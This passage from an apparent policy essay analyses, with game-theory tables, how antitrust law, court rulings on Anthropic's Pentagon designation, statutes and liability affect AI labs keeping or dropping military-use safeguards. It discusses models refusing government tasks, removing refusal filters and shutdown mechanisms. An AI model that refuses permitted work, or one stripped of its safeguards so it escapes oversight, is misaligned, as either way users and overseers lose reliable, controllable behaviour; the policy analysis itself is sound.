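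The Supreme Court sided with the FTC and held the boycott unlawful in itself (*per se*), so the FTC didn't have to prove market power. The Court was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low and that the new ones had improved representation, but said this made no difference. It also rejected the argument that the lawyers were only seeking a new law. Competitors may campaign together for legislation, even legislation that hurts their rivals, but these lawyers had restrained trade to get it. All nine justices agreed that the lawyers' aims did not excuse the boycott, though three did not join the part of the opinion about market power.

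The Court relied partly on its 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The engineers had argued that a ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court rejected that defense because antitrust law rests on the assumption that competition improves "all elements of a bargain," including safety. This is a serious problem for AI companies, whose best argument for a joint refusal would also be safety.

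### Refusing a use without asking for money

Both cases involved prices. Suppose instead that the leading AI labs agreed not to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans, but kept competing on price and quality for everything else.

The labs could argue that their agreement differs from the lawyers' boycott. The Court emphasized that the lawyers wanted more money for themselves, and contrasted them with the participants in a civil rights boycott that the First Amendment protected. Labs that turn down surveillance work are giving up revenue for a political principle. A court might therefore apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the agreement's actual effects on competition before deciding whether it is lawful.

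The government could reply that the agreement cuts the supply for one use to zero, in a market where the government may be the only customer, as the District was for the lawyers. It could add that a limit on use is a term of the bargain, so under the engineers' case competition should decide it. The Court also warned that every joint refusal to deal has an expressive element, so an exception for expressive boycotts would leave a "gaping hole" in antitrust law.

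The claim that the labs are giving up revenue is also weaker than it sounds. In the running example, joint refusal raises each lab's payoff from −3 to 0, or to 5 if the buyer gives in. The labs gain because neither risks losing the contract to the other, and antitrust law exists to preserve that risk. The labs could answer that 5 is only the payoff they would have received from a neutral buyer.

The form of the agreement would probably matter a lot. If the labs refused to sell anything until the Pentagon gave up its "any lawful use" term, they would look a lot like the lawyers. A narrow agreement about one use seems easier to defend. In either case, a system of fines would make a joint refusal more stable, but it would also make it easier to prosecute, because the fines would be strong evidence that the companies had made an agreement and not just reached the same decision separately. It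 is much safer for the companies to jointly ask Congress for a law, or for each to decide independently to keep its limit.

Besides its legal objection, the buyer could raise Emil Michael's complaint that limits set by suppliers are undemocratic. That complaint is stronger against four companies acting together, because the military would have no other supplier. The Washington lawyers, also acting together, took two weeks to get elected officials to approve a raise that those officials had previously failed to pass.

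### The slowdown suit and the waiver

The labs have already faced an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement much looser than a boycott. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies on September 18, 2026, according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs, who want to represent subscribers nationwide, argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

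Most of the alleged agreement took place in public. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis voiced support the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

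If a court accepts that public statements like these amount to an agreement, a company would take a risk by announcing that it will keep a limit as long as its rivals do. Subscribers would have less to complain about, though, because a ban on military surveillance wouldn't make their chatbots worse, so the government would be the more likely plaintiff.

Amodei expected the antitrust problem and wrote in the essay that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," and that it wouldn't need to take part in them. Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant safety measures that each lab can adopt alone. An agreement among labs on speed or on refusing a customer carries more legal risk.

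Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude. Regulators could instead publish guidance clarifying that labs may share test methods or accident reports, which would remove much of the legal uncertainty without protecting a cartel.

A waiver or guidance from the administration is unlikely to help companies that jointly refuse contract terms. The administration also runs the Pentagon, so it has little reason to let suppliers coordinate against its own terms. It could approve talks about testing while leaving talks about "any lawful use" exposed to prosecution. A waiver that protected a joint refusal would probably have to come from Congress.

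### What the White House accord covers

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. These companies include all four labs that the Pentagon had pressed to accept "all lawful purposes," so they are close to the group a joint refusal would need.

The text, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

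- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

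The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

These terms don't limit what a government may demand from a supplier. Although the president signed, all the duties fall on the companies. The auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended," so a company that loosened its model's refusals at the Pentagon's request could pass, because the model would be doing what the company intended. The listed areas don't include surveillance or autonomous weapons.

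In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race either, because each lab still chooses its own speed and gains as much from going faster as it would without the accord. Requiring the four layers by law wouldn't change that. A voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, since each lab would gain by breaking it.

The audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work, but labs in the model use some of the improvement to go faster. Suppose audits made safety research 25 percent more productive. If the labs didn't speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they respond by raising their research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Raising every lab's safety work to 25 percent of its computing power would cut the risk only to 54 percent by itself, but to 4 percent if combined with a common rule on speed.

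Gan doesn't model how well the audits catch problems. For a joint commitment on limits, the audits might be most useful for detecting whether a company has secretly dropped its limits, if the companies widened the audits to cover military versions and contract terms. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so they would also have to agree to share them with one another.

In Gan's model, the race slows only under a common rule or when every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. If they all publish, no lab can get ahead, and each bears the full danger its research adds. But publishing could weaken limits on use, because a contractor could use the findings to build the Pentagon a model without those limits.

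### What the Paris Call covers

On November 9, 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call. The governments include France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not list the United States, Google or xAI as signers. Even if the text had contained a joint refusal, the Pentagon could still have turned to at least two other suppliers, Google and xAI.

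The signers of the Paris Call promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, and agree to publish findings that aren't sensitive. Developers also commit to disclosing known risks, supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate," and having mechanisms to shut down models within their control. The French group CeSIA says the agreement lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

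Three passages come close to the dispute over military safeguards, but none restricts a buyer.

Developers acknowledge "the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards." A government that asks a supplier to remove a safeguard could arguably create that risk. But the passage puts no duty on governments, and it then discusses open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

The promise to maintain shutdown mechanisms could make a military buyer more suspicious, since the Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The problem is limited because the promise covers only models "within their control", which excludes any model the developer can no longer reach.

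Some governments have promised confidential channels where employees can report systemic risks without retaliation, but the United States has not. An employee who learned that a lab had secretly dropped a limit might use one, though a surveillance clause may not count as a systemic risk.

An accord would change the payoffs in Table D only if the buyer also made a promise, such as not to punish a supplier beyond declining to buy from it. Governments that signed the Paris Call could add such a promise for their own purchases. A holdout would then have some customers who had promised not to penalize it, though the promise wouldn't bind the Pentagon.

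### Standards, insurance and staff

Companies can also act together without agreeing to refuse anyone. Common technical standards are probably the safest option legally. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying work on standards, although the accord's regular meetings may still raise antitrust concerns.

A standard could turn part of Anthropic's weapons limit into something the Pentagon can test. For example, it might classify a model as unsuitable for choosing targets without human approval until the model's error rate falls below a set level. Officers would know the limit in advance, and it would expire when the technology improved. This wouldn't work for domestic surveillance, because the objection to that use doesn't depend on the model making mistakes.

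Other customers could help enforce a standard by buying only from certified companies. A company that dropped a safeguard would then lose its certificate and their business, which would act like a fine. An arrangement in which all the companies keep the safeguard would be stable only if the lost business were worth more than 4. But unless the certificate covered everything a company sold, the company could avoid the loss by selling a certified model to businesses and a different one to the military.

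Insurers could have a similar effect. If they refused to cover harm from certain military uses, or charged much more for it, dropping a safeguard would cost every insured company more. Insurers are likely to do this only where victims can bring claims, and people watched by a classified system may never find out. The government could also promise to cover a contractor's losses itself. Insurers have a stronger reason to set conditions on testing, because failures there can harm ordinary customers who can sue.

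Employees at different companies can coordinate too, as some at OpenAI and Google did in their brief supporting Anthropic. A brief asks a court for something, so it is far from a boycott, but it doesn't penalize a company that drops a safeguard.

Employees would put more pressure on the companies if they jointly pledged to leave any lab that drops its limits and to work for one that keeps them. Their moves would have the effect of a fine paid by the lab that drops its limits to the lab that keeps them. In Table D, the labs reach the threshold for joint keeping if these moves lower the first lab's payoff by 4 and raise the other's by the same amount. Above 5, Keep is the only equilibrium. Antitrust law generally gives employees more freedom to act together than it gives competing businesses, though a pledge about which customers their employer serves might not qualify.

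Such a pledge would have to be larger or more credible than the protests so far. The Google employees who signed the 2026 letter against the classified deal didn't commit to leaving, and the company went ahead. A pledge by a few dozen researchers whom every lab wants to hire might have more effect, especially if a holdout had already offered them jobs.

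## Test rules that bind the buyer: courts, statutes and liability

Unlike agreements among suppliers, courts and legislatures can change the buyer's powers. A court can cancel a penalty the buyer imposes, and a legislature can forbid the use the buyer wants to pay for. Liability law instead raises what companies lose when they drop a safeguard.

### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Hegseth relied on two laws when he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers only the Pentagon and grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 about attacks through a global technology industry. Agencies across the government can use section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, in September 2025.

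Under both laws, an official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the two laws word this requirement differently, and the differences mattered in court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
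| What the agency may do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it |
| Where the supplier can sue | A district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost 2-1 on September 25 |

### The California ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She also found that the company did not fall under section 3252, which she read as covering covert acts and hacks, because Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

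The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its record contained no mention of a milder measure, and its letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. Its regulation assigns the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order telling military contractors to end all business with the company.

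Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it acts as a regulator. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because the government had gone well beyond ending a contract. It had barred Anthropic from all federal work and told private companies to stay away from it.

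The same distinction between a penalty and a refusal to buy applies in the running example. A ruling that blocks only the penalty turns Table D into Table E, where one company drops its safeguard and the other keeps it, so the buyer still gets unrestricted AI. If the companies doubted that the buyer would go without AI when both keep their safeguards, the ruling would instead turn Table C into Table B, where both keep them.

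A court can save one safeguard without removing the whole penalty. In Table D, a company whose rival has dropped its safeguard does better by keeping its own once the expected penalty falls from 6 to below 1. Cutting the penalty by two-thirds, to 2, would not change the company's choice.

The buyer can also punish a company without announcing it. Lin noted that the Pentagon has broad discretion over which contractors it uses, so it could enforce Hegseth's order by quietly denying new work to firms that kept dealing with Anthropic. The posts by Trump and Hegseth were important evidence of retaliation. A buyer that learns from this case may say less next time, which would make retaliation harder for a supplier to prove.

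### The Washington ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion upholding the other designation (available from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). The majority thought the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work when needed, because restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also recently disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which the majority thought added to the uncertainty.

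Anthropic argued that section 4713 covers only hostile acts. The majority disagreed, as explained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. The majority read "manipulate" as only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" a system and "deny" as only "to decline to grant or allow" its use, so it considered what Anthropic did regardless of its reasons.

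On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, whereas Lin had found that the Constitution required notice before the government acted.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, concluding that Congress had written it against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor counts as a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

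The wording partly supports both sides. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law said "an adversary," which suggests that it wanted to reach beyond declared enemies. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe different threats. The government's lawyer had also used "manipulate" in its hostile sense. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, he describes the fear that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" so that it didn't work as the Pentagon expected.

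The two courts also saw the facts differently. Lin treated Claude's refusals as a minor problem. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version, which declined some requests, and Anthropic worked to fix this. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That fear is reasonable for refusals built into a model, but it applies less well to Anthropic's two disputed limits, which, as Lin found, were purely contractual and which the company had no technical means to enforce.

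The majority's reading may therefore put more pressure on effective safeguards than on weak ones. A filter that blocks a request during an operation "denies" a function more directly than a clause the company can't enforce. OpenAI runs such filters on its Pentagon work. The Pentagon accepted them, but if it changed its mind, the ruling would give it more leverage. A company worried about designation might keep a written limit but remove the technical control that enforces it.

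### How much of the penalty survived

Lin's ruling removed the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors, while the Washington ruling left Anthropic excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. The remaining exclusion seems fairly narrow in legal reach. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department had told the California court that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, or even as a general tool to write software for a national security system.

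Contractors may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised them to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor might give up Claude, though it is a useful tool, rather than risk losing its main customer by misjudging the exclusion. The surviving penalty could therefore be well above 1 in the running example, even if the formal exclusion alone is worth less than 1.

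### A penalty that stands while the case runs

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11 to suspend the designation, and the court refused on April 8. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict. But the harm extended beyond one company's finances, because other suppliers could see what happened to a holdout and adjust their own choices.

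Suppose that the penalty of 6 builds up evenly over a two-year contract, at 0.25 a month, and that a court can stop it but not restore what the company has already lost. The next table assumes that the company will eventually win and that its rival has already dropped.

| When a court stops the penalty | Penalty suffered by then | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| After 27 days | 0.2 | Keep |
| After 4 months | 1 | Either |
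| After 7 months | 1.75 | Drop |

The California court blocked the government's measures 27 days after Hegseth's post, while the Washington court took almost seven months to rule. If a ruling took seven months, a company would drop its safeguard even if it knew it would win. If a ruling took 27 days, the company would still have to be about 87 percent sure of winning before keeping the safeguard was the better choice.

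Real losses probably come faster than this, since a customer that leaves in the first month may not return. Winning in court doesn't recover the money either, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies, lets courts cancel an unlawful action but not award damages. Suspending a penalty early may therefore protect a safeguard better than a strong final judgment.

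Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. But these three cases don't show how often the court declines to step in. Granting a rehearing would normally set aside the panel's judgment but would not suspend the designation. The government's appeal against Lin's first order was on hold until the D.C. Circuit panel ruled, so neither result is final.

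By early October the Pentagon had replaced Claude anyway. A later court victory might make future work possible and reassure other customers, but it wouldn't restore the position Anthropic had in February. The next company to refuse the buyer's terms would benefit more, because a clear ruling would make a penalty less likely from the start.

### Forbidding the use

If Congress bans a use, an "any lawful use" term no longer covers it. A company can then sign the term and keep its limit on that use, because the law imposes the same limit. The buyer gains nothing by paying to remove the limit, so for that use the companies are back in Table A, where both keep their limits. Lone and joint refusals both fail when the buyer can get the use from another supplier. A ban prevents this because it also binds suppliers that never had a limit.

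Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information about autonomous weapons instead of banning them. The defense authorization act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes its policy on these weapons, and the act for 2025 requires it to report yearly on their approval and deployment. The 2025 act also states a policy that humans must take positive action in decisions to use nuclear weapons. These provisions help outsiders see what the military is doing, but they leave most autonomous weapons lawful, so a buyer can still reward a supplier for allowing them.

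On surveillance, Congress came closer to a ban. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal records that they would otherwise need a court's permission to get. The Senate did not pass the bill, which would have addressed much of the gap that worried Anthropic but might not have covered every office in the Pentagon. In April 2026 Axios reported that Congress had stalled on military AI.

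Congress could instead regulate how the buyer treats suppliers. These rules would have different effects in the running example:

- A ban on designating a supplier because it openly insists on a contract term would remove the penalty. Table D would become Table E.
- A ban on rejecting a bid because of a limit on use would restore Table A for every safeguard. It could also force the military to buy a system that it considers unfit for the job, so Congress would probably need exceptions, and the buyer would probably use them.
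- A rule that the Pentagon may decline to buy but must show a technical danger before doing anything more would mainly limit the penalty. It would leave the military free to choose its tools.

The last of these seems easiest to defend. It lets commanders choose their supplier, which both Anthropic and Lin accepted, and it requires evidence only when the government wants to affect a company's other business.

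The yearly defense authorization act is a likely place for such rules. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, including the act for 2021, which became law over Trump's veto. To judge whether the act for 2027 changes the payoffs, an analyst should look for a prohibition or a limit on spending, because a request for a report doesn't change the buyer's terms. The analyst should then check who can waive the rule and whether it covers contractors and intelligence agencies.

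A ban's definitions matter as much as the ban itself. A ban on weapons that fire "without appropriate human judgment" would let the Pentagon decide what is appropriate. A ban on any weapon that fires without a person's approval would be clearer, but it could outlaw interceptors that have only seconds to stop a missile. Congress could exempt defenses against incoming missiles and drones, which would address the cases Michael raised.

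### Why a directive binds less than a statute

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. But the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent, and the department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

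A regulation is somewhat firmer. Lin faulted the Pentagon for having the wrong official write the risk assessment, because the department has to follow its own regulations until it changes them. An agency usually has to go through a public process to change a regulation, but it doesn't need new legislation. Only Congress can change a statute, so a supplier can rely on a statute for longer than one secretary's term.

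Officials can still secretly interpret a statute to allow more than it does. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a law covering records "relevant" to an investigation, which the public learned only in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the program, and Congress ended it. A ban on AI surveillance would need inspectors with access to classified systems to keep the buyer from interpreting it just as loosely.

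### Should elected bodies set the limits?

There is a good case for Michael's view that limits set by suppliers are undemocratic. Voters can remove a legislator but not a chief executive. A law also comes from a public debate in which soldiers, civil liberties groups and suppliers can all take part, and it treats every company alike. Even a popular limit is weak if it depends on one company's bargaining position, because a competitor or the company's next chief executive can abandon it.

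Suppliers reply that law lags behind technology. The phone records program ran for nine years, two of them after the public knew about it, and AI changes much faster than that. A president who wants to keep using AI for some purpose can also veto a ban on it, so opponents may need two-thirds of both houses to pass one. Congress may therefore be silent because it hasn't agreed on an answer yet, not because it approves.

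Both arguments are partly right. Elected bodies have the better claim to set a permanent rule, but that doesn't mean a supplier must help with every use they haven't considered. The supplier and the military could agree on a limit that ends when Congress passes a law permitting or forbidding the use. Until then, the military could buy from someone else.

This would not satisfy a buyer that treats anything not forbidden as permitted, but the only remaining disagreement would be about who decides in the meantime. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, already accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He also agrees with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by citing national security.

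### Making a dropped safeguard expensive

Liability adds to c, a company's own cost of dropping its safeguard. In the running example, dropping already costs a company 6, made up of 4 for c and 2 for its own share of the harm. Under Table D's terms, dropping is worth as much as 11, so Keep is dominant only if liability adds more than 5. If the contract worth 10 stands for $200 million, liability must add more than $100 million. A 10 percent chance of a $1.2 billion judgment would be enough, because its expected cost is $120 million.

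This works only if the company is liable when it drops the safeguard and not when it keeps it. If victims could sue it either way, the extra cost would be the same for both choices and wouldn't affect the decision. The liability needed isn't much smaller when a court has already blocked the penalty. In Table E, it must still exceed 4, because a company that drops the safeguard alone wins the whole contract.

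A victim would often have nobody to sue but the supplier, because the law that allows people to sue the US government for injuries excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. But several rules also protect the supplier, especially when it was following the government's orders.

The main one comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia, and its copilot survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect under state law if it meets three conditions:

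- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that liability would lead contractors to refuse the government's design or charge more for it. Those same effects make liability useful for protecting a safeguard. The defense is therefore likely to be strongest when the buyer orders the safeguard's removal. If a company thinks the defense has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, the expected cost in the example falls from $120 million to $24 million. That adds only 1.2 to c, so both companies drop the safeguard.

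A court might not treat every AI contract this way. "Any lawful use" doesn't look like a precise specification, because it doesn't specify how a model should work. An order to cut refusals of targeting requests below a stated rate looks more like one. A careful supplier would therefore want to get the order in writing and record its own warnings about the risks. Those documents could later show legislators or a court who chose to remove the safeguard and what they knew.

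The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use to get Claude without its limits, gives broader protection. Under the Act, nobody is liable for damages that result from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Staff might also be less angry with the company if it had no choice. An order could therefore remove a safeguard while reducing the liability and staff anger that the company would otherwise face for dropping it.

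The Act doesn't require the government to reimburse a company that ends up paying claims anyway. The government had used the Act to obtain Agent Orange, a herbicide that many Vietnam veterans blamed for their illnesses. The manufacturers settled the veterans' claims for $180 million in 1984. Two of them sought reimbursement from the government, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). A company that expects to settle to avoid bad publicity therefore still has some reason to be careful.

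The government can fill that gap with an indemnity, a promise to cover the supplier's losses. A 1958 law allows this for unusually hazardous defense work. An indemnity makes sense when the country needs a dangerous product that no insurer will cover, but the supplier then has less to lose because taxpayers pay for any losses it covers.

Congress can even remove liability after the fact. After 2001, phone companies helped the National Security Agency monitor communications without court orders, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits. In 2008 Congress told the courts to dismiss cases against companies that had received written assurances that the program was lawful. Qwest, a phone company that had reportedly refused to hand over calling records, gained no legal advantage over its rivals. An AI company that knows this history may take the threat of lawsuits less seriously from the start.

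Liability could protect a safeguard from the buyer only if Congress limited suppliers' immunity and indemnity. Congress could, for example, deny both to a supplier that removed a safeguard without an independent test of the resulting system. The supplier would then have a reason to insist on the test, even when the buyer was in a hurry.

### Dividing the buyer's power

A buyer has less leverage when it controls less of the spending. Suppose a neutral agency awards half of the contract in Table D and always splits it equally, leaving the hostile buyer only 5 to award. If the rival keeps its safeguard, a company that drops its own gains 5 and loses 6, so it does better to keep it. If the rival drops its safeguard, the company still gains 8.5 by dropping too, mostly by avoiding the penalty. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which both companies can keep their safeguards if each trusts the other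 to do the same.

A court also has to do less when the spending is divided. Keep then becomes dominant once the penalty falls below 3.5, so the court only needs to cut the penalty in half. With a single buyer, even removing the whole penalty saves only one safeguard.

The neutral agency has to be independent in practice. After Trump's order in February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prohibited the use of Claude and the Securities and Exchange Commission moved to pull it from its systems, although Congress set up both as independent commissions. The Federal Reserve Board was among the few bodies in the lawsuit that took no part in this. That may be partly because its budget doesn't depend on Congress or the White House, but one example is weak evidence. A statute that let each agency choose its own AI supplier, and required a written reason for excluding one, would give officials some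 grounds to resist such an order.

Independent testing can separate judging whether a system works from choosing who wins the contract. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the military services to judge their own weapons. A major weapon can't enter full production until the director has reported on its tests. This rule mostly doesn't apply to AI models bought as commercial software. In 2025, Hegseth also ordered cuts that removed about half of the office's staff.

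An office like this could settle part of the dispute over autonomous weapons, because Anthropic's limit on their use was based mainly on reliability. Its tests couldn't settle whether the government should watch its own citizens. If a model failed the tests for autonomous weapons, the military would have its own reason not to use it, and if it passed, Anthropic would have a weaker case for keeping the limit.

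An independent reviewer could also check penalties before they take effect. If that review stopped nine in ten penalties that had no technical basis, the expected penalty for an openly stubborn but harmless supplier would fall from 6 to 0.6, which is below the threshold of 1. The supplier would also not have to wait months for a court.

Publication is a smaller step than any of these reforms, but it only helps if someone uses the information. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the required discussion of milder measures, and Congress did not ask for more. A law could require the Pentagon to publish the usage terms of every AI contract, with secret details removed, along with the number of requests that suppliers' filters blocked and how often officials had those blocks lifted. Legislators could then check whether a limit still had any effect before deciding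 whether to make it law.
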